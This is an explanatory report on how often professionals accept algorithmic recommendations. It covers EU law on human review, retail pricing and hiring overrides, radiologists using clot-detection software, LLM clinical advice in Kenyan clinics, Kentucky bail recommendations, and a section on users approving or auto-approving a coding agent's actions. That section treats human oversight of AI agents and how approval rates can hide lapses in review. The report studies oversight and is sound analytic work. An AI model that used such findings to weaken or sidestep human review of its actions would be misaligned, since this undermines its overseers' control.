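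### Nominal review in European law

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. If "solely" is taken literally, an agency could avoid the rule by having an official approve every result. Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, whose output isn't binding.

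The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

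After the SCHUFA ruling, an acceptance rate is relevant legal evidence, but a rate of 95% shouldn't be enough to decide a case. It doesn't measure how strongly officials draw on a score. The length of the Polish interviews would be better evidence of that. The ruling also concerned a private loan, and most police and prison work falls under a separate EU directive with its own rule on automated decisions. Privacy International makes a similar argument against the Home Office under Britain's version of Article 22, but the ruling does not bind British courts.

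Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in criminal risk assessment, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

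These requirements go beyond providing an override button, but they set no minimum time for reviewing each case and allow an agency to ask staff for reasons only when they disagree with the tool. Some of the tools described here, particularly the Polish points formula, may also be too simple to count as AI under the Act.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but it set a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities already used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and access to public benefits. Whether an agency introducing a new tool must already comply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

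## How often do managers follow pricing, ordering and hiring recommendations?

Managers at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, override about 7% of the prices that its software sets. Merchants at an American car-parts retailer rejected 71% of their software's suggestions to stop stocking a product. These decisions are closer to executive work than those made in courts or hospitals, because they determine what a company sells, what it charges and whom it hires, and because researchers can often measure the results in profit. Like the tools used in courts, this software cannot argue for its recommendations.

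### Setting prices

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. In each country, one manager decides every week which prices to cut and by how much. In 2008 Zara tested software that forecasts demand and recommends prices intended to maximize revenue. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries, so Zara gradually introduced the software elsewhere and expected managers to follow its recommendations voluntarily.

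*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined whether Zara managers followed recommended prices for women's clothing in 56 countries during the winter 2010 sale. Managers set the recommended price in 61.0% of cases where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% where a franchise ran them. Managers who chose a different price usually chose a lower one.

Franchise managers followed the software less than managers of Zara's own stores did. This could be because managers of Zara's own stores had to use the software, though they could override it, while franchise managers were free to ignore it. It could also be because managers of Zara's own stores all worked at headquarters in Spain, where colleagues may have influenced them, while franchise managers worked separately.

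Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca treat only an exact match as adherence, so a manager who cut a price slightly more than the software recommended counts as overriding it. But at least half of the recommendations were to leave the price alone, which a manager might well have done anyway. The records don't include the price a manager had in mind beforehand, so the software's influence is unknown.

At Zalando, the software's price takes effect unless somebody changes it. Category managers, who each look after part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a bigger discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these changes account for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

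Managers cannot have approved all of the other 93% of prices, because an average product category contains about 39,000 products, too many for anyone to consider each price. Zara's managers made a decision about every price every week, which is one reason their override rate was much higher.

A second group of managers then approves or rejects Zalando's changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. These managers check whether the overall level of discount suits their country and don't look at individual prices. Their role is like an executive's when signing off on a plan, and their approval is very weak evidence of whether they would agree with any particular price.

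Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, ran two experiments in which the company blocked some of the category managers' changes. The first covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and included only the half of the changes that software predicted would do worst. Over 15 days, blocking these changes raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase was so large partly because these products earned so little with the managers' discounts, and some made a combined loss.

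The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every change for 13 days. Among products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% but profit did not change significantly. Blocking the half of the changes that the software rated higher reduced profit. So the managers' discounts did not clearly help or harm the company on average, but some were much better than others, and the company could predict to some extent which. The profit figures may miss the later cost of unsold clothes, since two weeks is a short time in fashion.

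### Stocking shelves and forecasting sales

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reports that when software at a car-parts retailer flagged a product for replacement, merchants at head office kept the product 71.24% of the time. Stocking is harder for this retailer than for most shops because a car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car has broken down will go elsewhere if the part isn't there. The software chooses which products to flag by predicting demand for each part in each store. As with a drug alert, following a flag means reversing an earlier decision.

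To test the merchants' overrides, the retailer followed them in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The experiment ran for 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

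Managers can also intervene earlier, by changing the sales forecast that software uses to calculate orders. In a 2009 study of four companies, Fildes and colleagues found that large adjustments tended to make forecasts more accurate, while small ones often made them worse. Downward adjustments helped more often than upward ones, which suggests that forecasters were too optimistic. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that the effect also differed between companies. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited such adjustments.

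*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) measured profit directly, because more accurate forecasts don't necessarily increase it. In the experiment, which covered 17,476 products, a spare-parts chain let 24 merchants adjust the software's forecasts for some products and used the forecasts unchanged for the others. Profitability was 4.92% higher with the merchants' adjustments.

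These merchants intervened even more often than those in the earlier experiment. They changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, by roughly 15% on average. Their changes cut the forecasting error by about 60% for new products but had almost no effect on it for established ones.

The gains were uneven. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by how much gross margin they had earned the year before, and the top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain. The merchants' changes reduced profit on some products near the bottom of the ranking. This is consistent with merchants taking more care where more money was at stake, though the top tenth also had the most profit to gain.

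Merchants may have done better in the 2025 experiment because they contributed what they knew about demand and left the stocking decision to the software, whereas in the earlier experiment they overruled the software's decision. This explanation is untested, since the two experiments involved different decisions and neither compared the two arrangements directly.

### Hiring against a test score

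*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test of skills and personality, and software rated them green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

Hoffman and colleagues count an exception when a recruiter hires a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired, or a red applicant while leaving a yellow or green one unhired. Across 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires, the average exception rate was 22%. This rate is the share of possible exceptions that recruiters made, not the share of hires that went against the test.

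For example, suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. The yellow applicant was chosen over four green ones, which counts as four exceptions. If the recruiter had hired two yellow applicants, each would have been chosen over five green ones, for the maximum of ten exceptions. The exception rate is therefore 4 out of 10, or 40%, although half of the hires had the lower rating.

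The companies cared a lot about how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants.

Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that those recruiters were accepting shorter stays in return for better workers. Where data on output per hour were available, people hired by recruiters who made many exceptions were no more productive.

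Some applicants whom recruiters passed over were hired by the same company in a later month, which allows a more direct comparison. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The study's data don't include job offers, which is an important weakness. If every green applicant turns the job down and the recruiter then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception, so the 22% is probably too high. The link between exceptions and short stays remained when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen. They also caution that a manager's judgment may be more valuable in skilled jobs with more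 complex tasks.

### Why managers override

Managers sometimes know things that the software doesn't. While a new car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer for repairs, so a parts retailer has little sales history for that car's parts. The manufacturers who supply the dealers know how those parts are selling, and the merchants told Kesavan and Kushwaha that they often talk to these manufacturers. At Zalando, category managers follow fashion trends that may move too fast for the software. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that overriding forecasts helped when there was little past data or a lot of uncertainty.

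People don't always use extra information well. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* describes an experiment at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. The researcher built a model of each salesperson from that person's past prices and showed salespeople the prices their own models recommended. The models lacked some of what the salespeople knew about their customers. Huelden and colleagues note that the recommendations still raised profit, perhaps because the models applied each salesperson's own approach more consistently.

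A second reason for overriding is that the manager and the software may be aiming at different things. Hoffman and colleagues represent this with a simple formula for what a recruiter gets out of a hire:

recruiter's payoff = (1 − k) × worker's value to the company + k × recruiter's own preference

If k is 0, the recruiter wants what the company wants and makes an exception only when an interview or résumé reveals something the test missed. As k rises, the recruiter's personal preferences, such as a liking for people with similar interests, matter more. k can also represent honest mistakes, such as overconfidence in judging people at interview. The company sees the exception but can't tell from a single hire what caused it.

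Zara's software maximised revenue, and managers officially had the same goal, since their bonuses and other incentives were proportional to revenue. But before the software arrived, managers worked from weekly reports on stock and sales, and usually cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They seem to have kept doing so afterwards.

A shop can take in less money by selling all its stock than by selling part of it at a higher price. Suppose it has 100 jumpers left and can sell 60 at €20, for €1,200, or all 100 at €10, for €1,000. The software would recommend €20, but a manager who dislikes leaving 40 jumpers unsold would choose €10.

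The records fit this account. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the recommended price for each extra week the stock was likely to last. They were also 2.6 points more likely to override it for each additional price category in a product group, perhaps because they kept their old habit of merging categories to simplify the job. In franchises, each additional category made an override 1.5 points less likely, possibly because busier managers were glad to leave the work to the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that they can't prove what the managers were thinking.

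Research at the other large retailer found that overrides did harm when stakeholder pressure or badly designed incentives influenced them. For instance, a forecaster whose sales department wants plenty of stock has a reason to raise an accurate forecast.

Managers may also override because they want to do something. At Zara, the median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by 19.9%. The small adjustments that made forecasts worse in Fildes and colleagues' study seem similar, since someone with important news about demand would presumably make a large change. But a wish to act is hard to separate from other motives. Zara's managers may have cut prices because they were worried about unsold stock, and might have left prices alone if little stock remained.

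In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment with software that recommends when to reorder stock, store managers rushed to order when the software recommended no order and put off ordering when it recommended one. They may have just wanted to decide the timing themselves, since a preference for action would not explain the delays.

People may override a recommendation because they have information that the software lacks, or to save themselves effort. Warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, sometimes packed goods in a smaller box than the software recommended because it did not account for items that could fold. They also sometimes chose a larger box, and researchers who studied them suspected that they did this to make packing easier.

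### What feedback and incentives change

Zara tried to get managers to follow the software's recommendations more often by changing what they saw on the screen. In the summer 2011 sale, the software began showing each manager a revenue score, which compared clearance revenue so far with the value of the starting stock at full price. A year later, it also showed the manager's score from the same week of the previous year.

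The score alone had no significant effect. After Zara added the comparison, franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers in own-store countries, bringing the two groups to a similar level. A score of 43, for example, is much more useful next to last year's 48, which helps a manager judge whether 43 is good.

Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, so no group of managers went without it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used own-store managers as a comparison because they had helped to design the new screen, whereas franchise managers had not. But own-store managers saw the same new figures. The 9.5-point estimate would be too low if the figures also raised own-store managers' adherence, and too high if franchise managers were catching up anyway as they got used to the software.

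The change seemed to work best on the managers who had followed the software least. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the lowest quarter of franchise managers and fell by 4.7 points among the highest quarter. Some of this would probably have happened without new feedback, because people with an unusually low or high rate in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

By winter 2013, adherence and the revenue score were higher than in 2010. The rise in revenue is encouraging but could have other causes, such as more popular clothes. Managers still overrode more than 30% of recommendations on average.

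The Zara study is better evidence about feedback than about pay, because the managers' pay scheme did not change. But it does show that paying managers for the result the software maximises isn't enough to make them follow its recommendations. They also have to believe that the recommendations produce that result, and Zara's managers had spent years learning a different method.

Companies can also raise adherence by changing the recommendations, as Alibaba did when it adjusted the ones that workers were likely to reject, or by making an unsuccessful override more costly to the manager. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse the second possibility mathematically. Applied to a merchant whose software recommends against stocking a new product, their model implies that the merchant will stock it only if:

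chance that it fails ≤ cost of missing a success ÷ (cost of missing a success + cost of a failure + blame for failing against advice)

If a missed success and a failure are equally bad for the merchant and nobody assigns blame, the merchant stocks the product whenever the chance of failure is 50% or less. If blame makes a failure twice as bad, the limit falls to 33%. A merchant who puts the chance of failure at 40% would then leave the product out, against their own judgment. Adherence would rise with no change in the merchant's opinion of the product or the software, and the company would lose the benefit of what the merchant knew.

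Of the managers described here, Zara's country managers were the most clearly evaluated on results. They made hundreds of pricing decisions a week, saw sales figures within days, and earned more when revenue rose. Recruiters had weaker feedback. Hoffman and colleagues were told that recruiters often had targets or incentives, but the researchers had no systematic data on these, and recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired. The experiments at Zalando and the parts retailers measured how overrides affected profit, but that doesn't mean the companies had been evaluating individual managers on this.

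Even recruiters who see regular results never learn how rejected applicants would have done. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker learns the outcome only after choosing to act. In some situations, even a rational person never discovers how good the tool is and keeps overruling it indefinitely. Many executives are in a worse position than recruiters because they make fewer decisions of any one kind and the results can take years.

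## Do professionals accept more as they get used to an AI tool?

Professionals don't always accept more of a tool's recommendations as they get used to it. In the hospital system with the clot-detecting software, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and about 12% by the second. But judges in Kentucky and Virginia used their risk scores less over time. Where acceptance does rise, professionals may have learned that the tool is good or may have stopped checking it, and the acceptance rate alone can't distinguish the two.

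### Radiologists and the clot software

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists signed off between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, and nearly half of the scans predate its introduction. The agreement figures are based on 53,880 later scans for which the software's prediction is available. Only 187 of the radiologists worked in that later period.

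The average radiologist agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. Agreement across all scans was 96.7%, but software that never flagged anything would have matched 89.5% of the radiologists' reports because clots are so rare.

By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the flagged clots, while the most sceptical 5% still rejected about half or more. Chance must account for some of this spread, because most radiologists saw few flagged scans. The software flagged roughly 5,700 scans in all, or about 31 per radiologist over the whole period. If all radiologists were equally sceptical, each rejecting 16% of flags in the long run, and each saw five flags in a year, about 42% would still reject none that year and about 18% would reject at least two.

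Women rejected 12% of flagged clots and men 18%, a barely statistically significant difference. Years of experience and time of day made no clear difference. Radiologists on night shifts rejected 15% of flags and those on day shifts 18%, a gap that could easily be chance.

The vendor's record of how often each radiologist's cursor hovered over the alerts shows a stranger pattern. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by this measure:

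| Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over (group average) | Agreement when the software flagged a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Agreement was highest among radiologists who looked at about a quarter of the alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who seldom looked were relying on their own reading, while those who looked most often were examining the software's evidence and finding mistakes in it. But disagreement may instead cause the frequent looking, because a radiologist who sees no clot where the software reports one has a good reason to look at its picture. Each group also contains only about 38 people.

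### Did the same radiologists change their minds?

The fall in rejections from 30% to 12% may overstate how much individual radiologists changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues count the years from the first installation in 2019 and give each site equal weight in the average. The three largest sites had the software from the start, and three smaller ones joined between July and November 2020. If radiologists at the smaller sites rejected fewer flags from the beginning, adding those sites would have lowered the average even if nobody had changed. Radiologists also joined and left, and the average one appears in the data for less than two years of the software's use.

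The number of diagnoses is another reason for caution. The software flagged about 10.7% of scans. If it kept flagging the same kinds of scan and radiologists' rejection rate fell by 18 percentage points, they would have reported clots in nearly 12 of every 100 scans instead of the usual 10. But the share of scans with a reported clot was 10.1% before the software and 10.3% with it, with no discernible change before, during or after the rollout. Other changes may have hidden the increase, since the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. Or the software may have started raising fewer false alarms, which would reduce rejections even if radiologists trusted it no more than before.

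The staggered rollout should eventually help settle this, because sites that had the software can be compared with sites that were still waiting for it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to make that comparison but have not yet published it. For now, there is no estimate of how many flagged clots radiologists would have found by themselves, and therefore no estimate of the software's influence.

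### Learning or growing automation bias?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the software was usually right, and so trusted it more. Or they may have come to rely on it too much and examined the scans less critically, which would be automation bias. In either case, hospitals' fear of liability for a missed clot could push radiologists towards agreeing with the software.

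To tell these apart, one has to know which flags were wrong. Suppose the software flags 100 clots a year, of which 85 are real and 15 are false alarms. In the first year radiologists accept 65 of the real ones and 5 of the false ones, so they reject 30. The table shows three ways in which rejections could fall to 12:

| | Real clots accepted (of 85) | False alarms accepted (of 15) | Flags rejected |
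|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 65 | 5 | 30 |
| Second year, if they learned which flags to trust | 83 | 5 | 12 |
| Second year, if they trusted all flags more | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| Second year, if they stopped catching false alarms | 73 | 15 | 12 |

Radiologists who learned which flags to trust accept more of the software's correct flags but no more of its incorrect ones. Those who stopped catching false alarms find 8 more clots but also make 10 more false diagnoses, the outcome people fear from automation bias.

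It is harder to tell whether radiologists who trusted all flags more show automation bias. Their acceptance rises by nearly 20 points whether the software is right or wrong. Because most flags are correct, these radiologists find 15 more clots but make 3 more false diagnoses. Doctors may well think that a good tradeoff, since more than 30% of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who get treatment. A radiologist who can't tell which flags are wrong, and who correctly learns that few are, should accept flags more often. Accepting a false flag is automation bias only if a careful radiologist would have seen from the scan that it was false.

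An equal rise therefore shows that professionals have not become better at spotting the tool's mistakes. Whether they have become worse at their jobs depends on how often the tool is wrong and how serious each kind of error is.

A hospital could run this test by asking other radiologists to read a sample of old scans without seeing the flag or the original report. The clot study has no such second reading, and its closest substitute is a group of patients who were scanned again within 30 days. Among patients whose flagged clot had been rejected on the first scan, a radiologist and the software agreed on the second scan that 65% had no clot and 31% had one. Those percentages appear to describe only 26 patients, some of whom may have developed a new clot between scans. They also can't show whether rejections became more or less accurate over the years.

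There is no clear sign that radiologists gave each scan less attention. The average time from a doctor's order to a diagnosis stayed near 3.6 hours, even though the average radiologist's monthly number of these scans nearly doubled. But that time includes the wait for the scanner, so a radiologist could halve the minutes spent looking at the images without changing the total much.

### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

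The clot software gives a yes-or-no answer to one question. Tools built on large language models, which generate text, can comment on a whole case and explain their advice. The longest record of clinicians using such a tool comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. They have had a tool called AI Consult since February 2024. In these studies it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now outdated.

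In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they pressed it in 4% of consultations at the start and 47% eight months later, and that their confidence in the tool grew.

Clinicians can evidently get into the habit of using a tool without it having much effect on their decisions. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of physicians to review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice.

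This study also separates good advice from bad, which the test for automation bias requires. The panel considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of these (58%). By contrast, Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the advice that would have made a patient safer.

Clinicians followed the tool more often when it was wrong, but this may reflect attachment to their first plan more than deference to the software. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the harmful cases that the panel had rated as major, they found that many were matters of judgment. In most of those, the tool had failed to object to a test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who never changed anything would count as following all such advice, and none of the advice that called for a correction. The study covers only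 three months, so it can't show whether either rate was rising.

The second version of Penda's tool checks the notes automatically as the clinician writes them. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up for serious concerns. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to follow it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) followed Penda's introduction of an AI tool in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. For the other half, it ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The silent group provides a count of how often clinicians would have fixed the same problems without any alert, which most records lack.

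Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved. At first it was between 35% and 40% whether or not clinicians saw the alerts, so the alerts were having very little effect. By the end it had fallen to 20% among clinicians who saw them and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

Familiarity probably explains little of the improvement. After the first month, Penda began telling clinicians how many visits they had left in red and how they compared with their colleagues. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Penda had also found that alerts arrived too slowly and had cut the average wait to less than three seconds. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when it was awkward to change anything, so Penda asked them to write during the visit. These changes came so close together that nobody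 can tell which mattered most. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved for a while and then slipped back.

Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering alerts. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. If clinicians had kept fixing flagged problems as rarely as they did at the start, this drop would have reduced the share of visits left in red from about 37% to about 29%. The rest of the fall, to 20%, would then come from clinicians acting on more of the alerts they saw. So roughly half of the improvement may have come from clinicians changing how they worked before any alert appeared, which an acceptance rate for alerts would not measure.

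Greater acceptance seems to have been an improvement here. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the notes. Treatment errors were 4% less common among clinicians with the tool in the first month, a difference small enough to be chance, and 13% less common in the following seven weeks. Clinicians could still have followed some bad alerts, but the benefit of the good ones must have outweighed the harm. However, the raters judged only what clinicians had written. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, also paid for the study, selected the raters and supplied several of the authors.

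*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of the same version, which independent researchers led from April to July 2025. Experts reviewed 1,000 consultations with red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of them, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The acceptance rate is therefore about 20% if only following all of the advice counts, and 77% if following part of it also counts.

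The experts considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 4% of these cases, and thought clinicians' responses to it were unjustified in 72%. Clinicians who had used the tool for months were, if anything, still following too little of its advice. The trial introduced no new incentives to follow the alerts, so clinicians apparently did not need a new campaign to keep responding, though Penda's earlier coaching may still have had an effect. The trial did not report whether acceptance changed over the twelve weeks, and it found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

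Clinicians at two clinics in Nigeria seem to have been more responsive than those in Nairobi. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, asked health workers to draft a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and then revise the plan if they wished. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients. The first drafts show what each health worker would have done without the feedback. But asking them to reconsider every plan itself encouraged changes, while busy clinicians in Nairobi could close the tool's window and carry on.

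### Approving a coding agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents make far more approval decisions than clinicians do. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes software through a series of actions, like editing a file or running a command. By default, it has traditionally asked the user's permission before each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

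Anthropic cites this as a sign that review can become a habit, and it may be right. But it was also arguing for a new default under which the agent asks less often, and it acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, such as opening the file that contains the bug a programmer asked it to fix. If only 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfectly attentive programmer would also approve 97% of them. As with the clot software, it would be more useful to know what share of the dangerous commands users approve, and whether that share grows.

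The size of the decision seems to matter too. A blog post, *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), reports that users approved single commands almost automatically but turned down plans for whole tasks more often. A plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command, which may mean little on its own.

According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, an online wiki, Anthropic's research also found that the use of automatic approval, which lets the agent proceed without asking, rises from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

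Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise, in which they stop approving every step and intervene when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the change in roughly this way. This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate is weak evidence that they pay more attention. A user who has to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing the next request, but once the requests are gone, the user can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions should therefore become more common even if the user is no more vigilant.

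The rise in automatic approval could also have causes other than growing trust. Some users may be changing a default setting that never suited them, according to Anthropic's report, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. People who dislike the agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the most experienced group would contain more enthusiasts even if nobody's opinion had changed.

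Automatic approval also distorts the 97% approval rate. Suppose half of a company's programmers approve every request, the other half approve 94%, and both halves get the same number of requests. The overall rate is 97%. If everyone in the first half then turns on automatic approval, they stop getting requests, and the measured rate falls to 94%. Someone reading the company's records could conclude that its programmers had become more careful, when half of them had stopped reviewing individual actions.

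### Why acceptance rises for some tools and fades for others

Professionals are most likely to come to trust a tool when they can check its advice quickly. The clot software marks the suspicious spot on the image, so a radiologist can judge within moments whether it is a clot, but a judge can't check a risk score that way. If users can't tell that a tool is good, there is no reason to expect them to accept more of its advice over time.

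The risk of blame probably also affects radiologists and judges in opposite ways. A radiologist who dismisses a flag and misses a clot has left a record of ignoring a warning, while judges risk blame mainly for releasing people. Over time, radiologists could therefore follow their software more often and judges less often, regardless of what they have learned about its accuracy.

Professionals seem to tire of advice sooner when it involves extra work than when it gives them new information. Doctors responded less and less to the alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, perhaps because each one was a request for the same favour, but their acceptance of the genetic warnings about painkillers held steady. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the two examples differ in many other ways.

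Management can affect acceptance more than time spent with a tool. Penda's clinicians still ignored most of their alerts after a month to get used to them, but responded to far more once the company sped up the software, coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Time alone had also done little at Zara, where franchise managers followed more price recommendations after the company let them compare their results with the previous year's.

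The developer of a language-model tool can replace the model behind it without changing anything on the screen. A clinician may have spent a year learning which of the tool's suggestions to distrust, but the new version may make different mistakes. The clinician's trust in the other suggestions, which was well founded with the old version, then continues out of habit without having been tested on the new one. Agweyu and colleagues recommend that health systems keep monitoring these tools after introducing them, much as regulators monitor new drugs.

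## Does calling an option "recommended" change the decision?

Kentucky judges released more people without money bail after a law made this the recommended option, even though the state calculated each person's risk exactly as before. In borderline cases, the recommendation made release without money bail about 30–40% more likely. Judges still rejected most of the recommendations.

A label effect is the change in decisions caused by marking an option as recommended while the prediction stays the same. Researchers can rarely measure it because most agencies introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, as Dane County did.

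### Kentucky before and after the recommendation

Kentucky's judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011. The new law then added a recommendation for people at low or moderate risk. Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, when the scoring did not change. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That could have changed the mix of people judges saw, so she excluded those offences.

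She compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who now had a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. In the low- and moderate-risk group, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. There was no similar rise in the high-risk group, which helps to rule out causes that would have affected everyone, such as a statewide shift towards leniency.

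Judges became more lenient at every score from 0 to 13. The rate rose by 15 points from 60% among people with a score of 0, and by 10 points from 18% among those with a score of 13, a much larger relative increase. The main weakness of this comparison is that the data begin less than three months before the law, which is a short period for checking whether the two groups had been following the same trend.

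Albright also compared people on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is hardly safer than someone with 14, but only the person with 13 got a recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release people just below the cutoff than people just above it.

The recommendation can't explain all of that gap. Judges heard "moderate" for people just below the cutoff and "high" for people just above it, and about 40% of the first group had a felony conviction, compared with about 60% of the second. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap in release was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation. Judges released 16% of people with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

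### Judges who had not heard the risk levels

Court employees did not have to mention the risk level until the law took effect, so some judges may have started hearing the prediction and the recommendation at the same time. If so, the 6.2 points would include some effect of the prediction.

To find out how often this happened, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk. People on both sides got the same recommendation, so a change in the gap there would suggest that more judges were hearing the risk levels.

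| Cutoff | Gap in release without money bail, before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate or high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The gap at the low-risk cutoff before the law was 80% of the gap afterward, which suggests that judges were already hearing the risk level in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the law gave them both the risk level and the recommendation. Hearing "moderate" instead of "high" could have raised the release rate by at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8) in those cases, or 1.6 points across all cases. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30–40% of the 16% baseline.

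This range looks more precise than it is. It leaves out the ordinary margin of error, and the 80% is uncertain because it is based on a 2-point change that was not statistically significant. If judges had heard the risk level in only 60% of cases, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about 2 points, or at zero if they had heard it in only 50%.

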